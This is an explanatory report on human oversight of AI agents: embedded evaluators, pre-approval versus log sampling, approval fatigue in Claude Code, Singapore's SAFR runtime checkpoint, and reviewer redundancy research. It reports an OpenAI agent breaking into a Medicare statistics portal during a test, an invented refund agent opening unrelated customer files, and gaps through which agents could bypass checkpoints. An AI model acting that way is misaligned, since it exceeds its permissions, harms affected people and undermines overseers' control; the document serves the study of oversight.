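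The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Until then, a company that stopped paying its auditor would break a promise and face embarrassment. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator works inside a laboratory for weeks or months, with access to its staff and systems, but is employed by another organisation. After Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

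ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's assignment. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Depending on the assignment, the firms can access unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers.

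This is far more than an outsider could learn from *Path to Astra*. An evaluator who reads the monitoring records can check whether a published test's finding of "no attempts" also holds in daily use. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord.

Critics argue that OpenAI's new safety program falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may discourage an engineer who thinks a launch went ahead too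 early from contacting the team.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Some restriction is reasonable, because internal messages contain personal matters and trade secrets, and a laboratory can't give six visitors access to everything on the first day. But private messages might also show a reviewer that somebody withdrew an objection two days before launch.

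Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how much independence an embedded evaluator can have. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

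These terms put the evaluators in a decent position to act as critics but give them little power to approve releases. The announced assignments end in reports, and none includes a vote on whether to release a model. If Apollo's four months began in mid-November, they would run until mid-March, and OpenAI could launch several models in that time. The evaluators will influence releases only if the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board asks for their findings before deciding.

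OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a requirement for approval. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that companies should have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this and what part governments would play. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests.

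OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores to help develop a common measure. The scores come from the company's internal code, and InfoCom reports that third parties can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. An embedded evaluator with the right access could at least recompute the scores, but none of the four announced assignments includes that job.

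## Approving actions in advance or checking logs afterwards

The release sign-off defines what the invented bank's agent may do, but someone still has to check what it does each day. A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, or read the log afterwards and correct anything that went wrong. Under the original £200 limit, the bank requires advance approval for 4,000 claims a month and relies on later review for the other 36,000.

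### What each method can catch

Approving actions in advance can prevent harm. If a reviewer rejects a £340 refund to a thief, the bank keeps its money, whereas an auditor who finds the same refund three weeks later can only try to recover it. Approval also causes delays. The agent finished its recommendation on the undelivered table at 14:02:40 and Reviewer 12 approved it at 14:31:05, so the customer waited 28 minutes for a review that took thirteen seconds. An agent that needs six approvals to finish a task could face this delay six times.

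Reviewing logs afterwards delays nobody, and the reviewer often knows more than an approver could have known. By then the restaurant may have contested the refund, or the courier may have found the parcel. The reviewer can also compare cases, which is how the analyst discovered that the agent had opened 31 unrelated files in each of 600 claims. Someone approving those claims one at a time might have thought each search was reasonable.

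But harm accumulates until someone checks the logs. After the April release, the agent wrongly refused about 60 claims per working day. Catching the fault on the first day would have limited it to about 60 customers, and catching it at the end of the first week to about 300. A monthly check would have come after all 900 wrongful refusals. The bank can pay these customers later, but it can't undo a missed rent payment, and an employee who has read a stranger's file will still know what was in it.

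The two methods also depend on each other. Log review shows whether approvers are doing their job, as in the thirteen-second example. It can also show which approvals the bank no longer needs. If reviewers approve 2,000 claims of one type and a careful recheck finds nothing wrong, the bank has a good argument for letting the agent pay claims of that type without approval.

### From operator to observer

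*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, describes five roles a person can have as an AI system takes on more of the work. The last column of the table applies these roles to the bank.

| Level | The person's role | Mills's example of what the AI does | At the disputes desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: uses the AI on demand | Summarises product terms | A handler asks for a summary of the courier's page and decides the claim herself |
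| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts together with the AI | Compares savings products with the user's input | The handler and the AI work through the evidence together |
| 3 | Consultant: gives guidance while the AI leads | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | The AI works through the claim and asks whether a blurred receipt is good enough |
| 4 | Approver: signs off key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | The AI prepares a £340 refund and Reviewer 12 approves it |
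| 5 | Observer: monitors what the AI does | Carries out approved actions and logs them for review | The AI pays £64 and someone watches the figures |

Mills describes the middle level in two ways. In his diagram, the AI leads and the person gives guidance, so the handler might only answer the question about the receipt. In his summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, but the person decides, so the handler chooses whether to pay the claim. A bank that uses these labels in its policy should specify which version it means, because the handler may later have to answer for the decision.

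As an operator or collaborator, a handler knows the details of a claim because she has worked on it. An approver first sees the claim when the work is finished, and has to judge it from whatever the screen shows. An observer has to decide which of 36,000 claims to look at and what a rise in refusals might mean, which takes some knowledge of statistics as well as experience with disputes. A bank that turns its best handlers into observers without training them may end up with poor observers as well as fewer good handlers.

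The risks change with the person's role. For operators, Mills worries mainly about accuracy and how far to rely on the AI. For collaborators and consultants, he adds the risk that they won't challenge the AI enough. For observers, the harder problems are consent, accountability, auditability and redress, because nobody is deciding each case. He notes that even approvers rely heavily on permissions and safeguards that others set in advance. Reviewer 12, for example, never sees a refund that the agent has split in two.

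Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous, and doesn't treat the five levels as stages that every system will pass through. A single system can operate at several levels at once, as the refund agent does, so the bank needs both approvers and observers.

### Approving all 40,000 claims

The bank could avoid level 5 by having a person approve every claim. At one minute each, 40,000 claims a month would take about 667 hours. A reviewer who spent seven hours a day approving claims, 21 days a month, would work 147 hours, so the bank would need about four and a half full-time reviewers.

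At Reviewer 12's speed of thirteen seconds per refund, the same work takes 144 hours, and one person can do it. The bank could say that a human approves every refund either way, so a manager with a tight budget would be tempted to choose the faster review.

Even a conscientious reviewer would have trouble staying alert. If the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, she sees one bad claim in every 50, or roughly one every 50 minutes. The right response to all the others is "approve", so she gets used to approving and has little practice at finding mistakes.

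### How often people say yes

Claude Code is an agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. The contrast with plans is more informative, since programmers evidently do disagree with the agent when it asks about something they want to think about. But users may reject a plan only because they wanted a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

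One response would be to ask people for fewer, broader approvals. A programmer may read a one-page plan carefully but ignore the 80 prompts that follow it. But the plan can't cover everything the agent will do, and the agent may depart from it when a command fails. Software would therefore have to compare the agent's commands with the plan and ask the programmer to review any that differ.

Many users have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. An organisation that counts only the prompts people answered would miss these rules and sessions.

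Users also grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on Anthropic's research. The share passes 40% by about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

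Experienced users therefore seem to be moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic describes trust as building steadily, but notes that the default settings required approval of each action, so some users may have been changing a setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start. A higher rate of interruptions could reflect harder tasks as well as closer attention.

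Resilient Cyber also cites an earlier approval rate of 93%. The later 97% could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent proposes fewer bad commands, or that Anthropic counted differently.

Approval rates can't show whether people are paying attention, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands they should have rejected. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

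Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully the more often they have to approve something. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who reached 50 prompts could also have been the ones who worked fastest.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so programmers may be more careful in their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the automated check may do less well with subtle ones.

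Evidence from real use also favors the automated check but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading.

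Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. Claude Code also goes back to asking for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. With this arrangement, people get fewer prompts, and each one is more likely to deserve some thought.

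The bank shouldn't assume that its own reviewers catch 13.6% of bad refunds, because reading a claim differs from reading a command in the middle of other work. But it can look for the same decline. If reviewers reject 2% of recommendations in the first hour of a shift and 0.5% in the last, and the queue mixes claims at random, the drop isn't due to the claims.

### How many records to check

A reviewer who reads the log afterwards can check a sample carefully instead of glancing at everything. She needs a larger sample to find rarer faults.

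Suppose a fraction p of the records is faulty and she draws n records at random. The chance that any one record is sound is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of drawing one or more faulty records, she needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

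n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of records are faulty, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so she needs 299 records. If 0.1% are faulty, she needs 2,995. Dividing three by p gives approximately the same result.

The formula doesn't include the total number of claims, so a bank with ten times as many would need the same 299 records, as long as the sample remained a small part of the whole. At five minutes each, 299 records take about 25 hours a month to review and 2,995 take about 250. With the smaller sample, reviewers spend five times as long on each claim they check as they would if they approved every claim at one minute each, and the work takes less than 4% of the total time.

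If all 299 records are sound, the bank has good evidence that fewer than 1% of claims are faulty, but not that none are. If 200 of the 40,000 claims were faulty, a sample of 299 would still miss them all about 22% of the time. If a single claim that month involved a disastrous mistake, the chance of the sample including it would be under 1%.

The reviewer also has to recognise the faults. If she spots only half of the faulty records she reads, the sample needed for a 1% fault rate doubles to 598. Sometimes she won't recognise any. The 600 claims in which the agent opened 31 extra files were 1.5% of the month's total, so a random sample of 299 would almost certainly have included one. But a reviewer who checked only whether the customer got the right refund would have marked them all correct.

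A small daily sample could have revealed the problem with the April release within a week. The agent handled about 28,500 claims over three weeks, and the 900 wrong refusals of phone claims were 3.2% of them. If someone had checked 20 random claims every working day, the first week's 100 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of those refusals. About 600 of the wrong refusals came after that first week.

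She couldn't have concluded much from one wrong refusal, since the agent also makes ordinary mistakes. On average, her 100 claims would have contained three wrongly refused phone claims and perhaps two unrelated errors. She would have had to notice that three of the five came from the phone line and pull more phone claims to see whether the pattern held. She couldn't have seen the pattern on a form that records only "correct" or "incorrect".

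### Sampling more where the risk is higher

In risk-weighted sampling, a reviewer checks a larger share of the cases where a fault is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose the bank can check 600 claims a month. A purely random sample would include only about 30 of the 2,000 claims from customers over 75, too few to show whether the agent treats them worse. The bank could instead check 300 claims from those customers and 300 from everyone else.

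Suppose the reviewers find 30 wrong decisions in the older group and five in the other. The combined rate, 35 out of 600 or 5.8%, overstates the agent's error rate because older customers are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The bank has to apply each group's error rate to all the customers in that group. That gives about 200 errors among the 2,000 older customers (10%) and 633 among the other 38,000, for an overall rate of 2.1%.

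The weights can reflect factors such as a large amount, a new card, a recent change to the agent or a type of claim it has rarely handled. But they can only reflect risks somebody has thought of. Nobody at the bank had thought of phone transcripts before April, so phone claims wouldn't have had a high weight. Every claim therefore needs some chance of selection, and part of the sample should stay purely random.

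The bank should also have someone outside the disputes department select the sample, after the agent has decided the claims. If the department knows by Monday which claims the auditor will check on Friday, it can tidy them up.

### Test cases with a known answer

A seeded test case is a fault placed among ordinary cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, with software that sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment worked the same way.

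The bank could add 40 invented claims with forged receipts or wrong amounts to the month's 4,000 approvals. If reviewers reject 14 of the 40, they catch 35%. That would be close to the result of the validators' recheck of old claims, which suggested that reviewers catch about a third of the agent's mistakes. This test would also be much quicker than the recheck, because nobody has to decide 1,000 old claims again.

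The result depends heavily on the faults chosen. If every forged receipt has the wrong date, the test shows only whether reviewers check dates. The bank can get more realistic cases by copying mistakes that customers or restaurants reported earlier, with the names changed. It should also plant faults in the log, such as a record of a file opened for no reason, to test the people who review it afterwards.

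The payment software must be unable to pay a seeded claim, whatever the reviewer decides, and the bank must leave these claims out of its normal statistics. Reviewers should know that seeded claims exist but not which ones they are. If the bank punishes people for every miss, they may start rejecting anything unusual, and customers with honest but unusual claims will have to wait. If nearly everyone misses the same fault, the bank should check whether the review screen is the cause before it examines the reviewers' performance.

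### Deciding which actions need approval

Mills expects retail finance firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and to use stronger controls for tasks that are high in value or matter more to the customer. He says people can approve an action beforehand, supervise the work as it happens, or review only unusual cases, which is called review by exception. The cloud provider AWS similarly advises companies that build agents to let low-risk, reversible actions proceed without human involvement, notify an operator of medium-risk actions as they proceed, and hold high-risk or irreversible actions for approval.

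Both schemes depend on how a firm judges risk, and the amount of money is only part of that risk. At the bank, how easily a refund can be reversed depends on where the money goes. A refund to a card the customer has held for ten years is fairly easy to recover, but one sent to a card added yesterday may be gone within the hour. A wrong refusal is easy to reverse in theory, but only if the customer complains.

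The bank also has to consider how uncertain the decision is. Signs that others can check, such as a missing order number or a type of claim that nobody has tested the agent on, are safer than the agent's own confidence rating, because a model that misreads a receipt may still give a high rating. The bank could also run the claim twice with slightly different wording and send it to a person if the answers differ.

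| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Value | Uncertainty | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund £64 to the card that paid, shop confirms the double charge | Usually | Low | Low | Pay, then include in the random sample |
| Refund £150 to a card added yesterday | Rarely | Low | High | Approval, or a hold before payment |
| Refund £900 to the card that paid, shop confirms the double charge | Usually | High | Low | Quick approval |
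| Refuse a £90 phone claim with no order number | Yes, if someone notices | Low | High | A person looks before the refusal goes out |
| Open an unrelated customer's file | No | No payment | Purpose unclear | Block |

This would be a better use of reviewers' time than the £200 limit alone, which sends every £210 refund to a person and lets the £150 refund to a new card through. It is also more complicated, because the bank has to test each extra rule, explain it to staff and keep it up to date. A small firm might sensibly stay with a single limit and a list of forbidden actions.

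A hold before payment is a compromise between the two methods. The agent decides on the refund at once, but the money leaves 24 hours later, so the security officer can search the day's pending refunds for suspicious patterns. If 40 new cards are due refunds for the same forged receipt, he can stop all 40. An approver who saw only one or two of them probably wouldn't have noticed the pattern. Honest customers also wait a day, so the bank would want to use the hold only where it couldn't easily get the money back.

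### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published a white paper on making such decisions automatically while an agent works. Its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), is separate from the MAS guidelines on AI risk. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

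SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent's proposed action arrives there with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the four components that handle it:

- Agent identity ties the action to a registered agent and checks this before anything else happens.
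- The controls repository is the institution's rulebook, drawn from law, internal policy, product rules and the user's own instructions.
- The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and picks one of four outcomes.
- The audit log records every one of these decisions in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The four outcomes are to deny the action, escalate it to a person for review, execute it automatically or "observe" it. An observed action goes ahead, but the system flags it for monitoring, as Fintech News Singapore explains. At the bank, the engine might pay the £64 refund automatically, and pay a £180 refund of an unusual type but flag it for monitoring. It might escalate the £340 refund and deny a refund to someone else's card.

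The observe outcome is useful because it links approval to later review. The engine has already flagged the slightly odd cases, so the log reviewer can sample them more heavily. The bank would have to make sure that somebody reads them, because if the engine flags 3,000 a month and nobody has time for them, "observe" has the same effect as "pay".

According to Fintech News Singapore, the audit log includes the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. An auditor could see, for example, which rule permitted a £180 refund, consider whether that rule was sensible, and find every other action it allowed.

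The protection covers only the actions that the institution puts in scope. If the bank sends payments through the checkpoint but not database searches, the agent could open 31 unrelated files without the engine checking any of them. The engine would then correctly approve the refund, and its log of that decision would show no problem.

An institution can implement the checkpoint by having the agent produce the record before each action, or by having a gateway intercept the agent's calls to other systems. The agent's record should explain its purpose more fully than a gateway's would, but this method depends on the agent declaring everything it does. A gateway can also stop undeclared calls, provided that the agent has no other route to the payment system.

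*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that companies including Mastercard, Visa and Manulife contributed examples of use, and that MAS has since released an open-source version for others to experiment with. The examples show that companies can apply the design to their own work, but not how many bad actions it stops or how often it interrupts good ones. A bank would need both figures to set its thresholds.

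The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, argued in November 2026 that controls should get stronger as an agent gains more freedom to decide and its actions have larger effects. The next phase of SAFR will add a "know your agent" protocol, which is meant to let a bank find out whom a customer's agent represents and what the customer has authorised it to do. The refund agent may soon need this too, once customers use their own agents to dispute payments.

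### The Medicare portal

Escalation works only if a warning reaches somebody who can act on it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI reported finding no evidence of access to patients' records.

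Documents released in the Australian parliament in November show who learned of this and when. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and uses Australian times from September on.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | Nobody yet |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident after a review of past runs | OpenAI's security team |
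| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | Nobody yet at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | The team begins to check the report | Other technology executives at the agency |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness; the portal goes offline at 6pm | The Australian Signals Directorate, a national intelligence and cybersecurity agency |
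| 17 September | The agency's security chief gives a briefing | Senior advisers to the responsible minister |
| 19 September | The minister's team and officials pass on the news | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

The agent's access came to light in a retrospective review. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began an extensive review of its models' activity after the attack on Hugging Face in July, covering "billions" of evaluation and training runs. At one minute each, people would need nearly 17 million hours to approve one billion runs. Random sampling would help little, because reliably finding a fault that occurs in one run in 100 million requires a sample of about 300 million. At this scale, only software can do the first check, and it has to look for particular signs, such as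 an agent that keeps trying after a website has refused it.

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation for the second delay, that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false report would waste the agency's time, but Services Australia couldn't close the weakness until it knew about it. A two-line warning in August, with the details to follow, would have let the agency start its own investigation about four weeks earlier.

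The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. The inbox was open to the public and attracted hoaxes, and staff checked it once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. After reading the email, staff took about four days, including a weekend, to confirm the problem and take the portal offline. The agency rated the incident low-impact, and its security staff concentrated on verifying and fixing it. Its security chief had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by the afternoon of 19 September, when the minister's office asked him about it.

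The portal held no patients' records, so a low rating made some sense, but an AI agent that had broken into a government system was unusual enough to interest people who don't deal with ordinary software faults. The bank has the same problem with its 31 files, so staff should report such access even when the refund was correct.

The bank also needs a time limit for each step. It might give the security officer an hour to look at a serious alert, and 24 hours to warn any outside organisation whose systems the agent has entered, even if the investigation isn't finished. Before any incident, he should have the phone number of someone at the courier or the card network who will answer.

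## Whether additional approvers catch more errors

After approving a bad refund, the invented bank could require two reviewers to approve every refund above £200, so that a colleague might notice what Reviewer 12 misses in her thirteen-second review. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes, and whether each still checks as carefully when she knows the other is checking too.

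### Two reviewers who make different mistakes

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faulty refunds and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The 70% is generous, since the bank's own reviewers seem to catch only about a third. Suppose also that a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes independently of the first. A faulty refund then gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Together they catch 91%, and three such reviewers catch 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

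Adding reviewers also increases wrong rejections. If a refund needs every reviewer's approval, two reviewers together reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of good refunds, and three reject 14.3%.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organisations that choose between projects. In a hierarchy, as the paper defines it, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy one approval is enough, as when an entrepreneur whom one bank turns down borrows from another. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, in which a set number of members must agree, and works out how the best size and level of agreement depend on both kinds of error and on the cost of evaluating projects.

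The table applies these arrangements to the bank's 4,000 monthly recommendations above £200. If the agent gets 3% of them wrong, 120 are faulty and 3,880 are good.

| Arrangement | Faulty refunds stopped, of 120 | Good refunds rejected, of 3,880 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 84 | 194 |
| Hierarchy: both of two must approve | 109 | 378 |
| Hierarchy: all three must approve | 117 | 553 |
| Committee: two of three must approve | 94 | 28 |
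| Polyarchy: either of two may approve | 59 | 10 |

A second required approval stops 25 more faulty refunds but rejects 184 more good ones, so it benefits the bank only if paying a faulty refund does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For a third approval, the harm would have to be more than 20 times as great. The committee stops more faulty refunds than a single reviewer and rejects fewer good ones, but all three members have to read the claim, which triples the work.

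More reviewers could in theory remove nearly every error. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, mentions an engineering theorem that enough unreliable parts can form a completely reliable system, but he points out that this takes infinitely many parts, and so an infinite budget.

The figures in the table also hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Sah and Stiglitz noted in 1986 that an organisation's structure, including who gathers which information and who passes it to whom, affects the errors its members make. Both reviewers at the bank get most of their information from the agent they are checking.

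### Faults that neither reviewer can see

Suppose that 20% of the faults are invisible in the evidence that every reviewer receives. For example, the agent's summary may leave out that the courier recorded a delivery. A reviewer who still catches 70% of all faults must be catching 87.5% of the visible ones, because 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. A second reviewer with the same evidence can only catch visible faults that the first one missed. Together they catch

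0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) = 0.7875

or about 79%, where the simple model promised 91%. A third reviewer adds about one percentage point, and no number of reviewers can get past 80%.

The bank can't tell from ordinary approvals which of the two models is more accurate, because two reviewers who always agree might both be right or both be missing the same faults. It could find out by planting known faults in test cases. If each reviewer misses 30% of 200 planted faults and their mistakes are unrelated, about 18 faults should get past both of them, compared with about 42 if they share the blind spot. Some of the planted faults would have to be ones that the agent's summary hides, because a test with only visible faults wouldn't reveal it.

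### Reviewers who rely on each other

A second reviewer may also change how hard the first one works. Two reviewers who each independently catch a share r of the faults together catch 1 − (1 − r)², which is 70% when r is about 45%. So if sharing the task lowers each reviewer's rate from 70% to below about 45%, the bank catches fewer faults with two reviewers than with one. If 20% of faults are invisible to both reviewers, this threshold rises to about 52%.

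A drop of that size would be large, but psychologists have found that people often put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task, a tendency called social loafing. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task closer to a reviewer's job.

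Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether two people catch more failures than one when monitoring an automated system alongside other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner checked the system less often, and the pairs found no more failures than people working alone.

An incident in the US Air Force suggests that the danger also exists outside laboratories. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber. Several people were supposed to inspect the missiles before take-off, but one of the bomber's crew looked only at those under one wing, which carried no warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads had left storage. Each person could easily have assumed that somebody earlier had looked properly.

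None of these findings involves AI, nor do the later ones from aviation, medicine, bribery and nuclear security. They all concern people who share a checking task, so similar effects probably occur when several people review an AI system's work, but a bank can't assume the percentages will be the same.

### Automation bias in flight crews

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

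Skitka first compared 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft with or without an automated monitoring aid. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events that needed a response. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. But students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

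She then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students flying alone with 48 crews of two. Both crew members were responsible for watching the instruments, though only the pilot pressed the buttons. Participants knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid sometimes made mistakes. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each. The second crew member had no significant effect on either figure.

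If people flying alone miss about 31% of such events, two people watching independently should miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. A difference that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews in each group. The result therefore counts strongly against the simple model of two independent watchers, though it doesn't rule out a benefit too small for the study to detect.

The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which Skitka used to represent a co-pilot's other duties. This made the test less favourable to two-person crews, but it was still fair because a second reviewer at the bank would also have her own queue.

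Skitka also tested other remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and training that told people they must verify the instructions didn't significantly reduce errors. Explaining the two kinds of errors and how to avoid them cut commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots, who had the relevant experience that Skitka's students lacked. The pilots worked in crews of two in a flight simulator, and automation bias persisted. Neither training nor a prompt to verify helped. After a false engine-fire warning, some pilots remembered seeing other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. The study had no solo pilots, so the comparison with pilots flying alone relies on earlier experiments.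 Skitka's student study had a proper control group, but it also did not find that a second person solved the problem.

### Double-checking medication

Hospitals have more experience with second checks than almost any other workplace, and many require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before one gives it to the patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) notes that "double-check" covers quite different procedures. The second nurse may work out the dose herself (an independent check), or she may already know her colleague's answer and confirm it (a "primed" check), and the signature on the chart does not show which she did.

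*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes one of the older comparisons, which found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a 29% reduction. The researchers doubted that so small a reduction mattered clinically. A second nurse who caught 70% of the errors the first nurse missed would have cut the rate to about 0.9. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but it too observed ordinary practice, so the wards or patients could have differed in other ways.

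A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* states the review's conclusion more strongly, as showing that double-checking isn't effective the way nurses do it. The weaker wording is safer because most of the reviewed studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent, so they may have tested a procedure that few nurses followed.

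In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital. Of 3,563 doses that required a double-check, only 36 got an independent one. More than nine in ten got a primed check, and the researchers found no significant link between those checks and fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, or they may have asked for help when something seemed odd. In the second case, the bank might benefit more from letting Reviewer 12 call in a colleague than from assigning her one automatically.

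Simulations show in more detail how a second check fails. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were present when nurses did their double-check, and all 29 went on to reach the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but didn't notice it. In the other 15, the check didn't cover that step. These emergencies involved much more time pressure than most wards have, but *Opioid Room of Horrors* also found weak checking in an exercise on ordinary drug administration. Hospital staff carried out a median of one of seven double-check items. The most common was the dose, which 48% checked.

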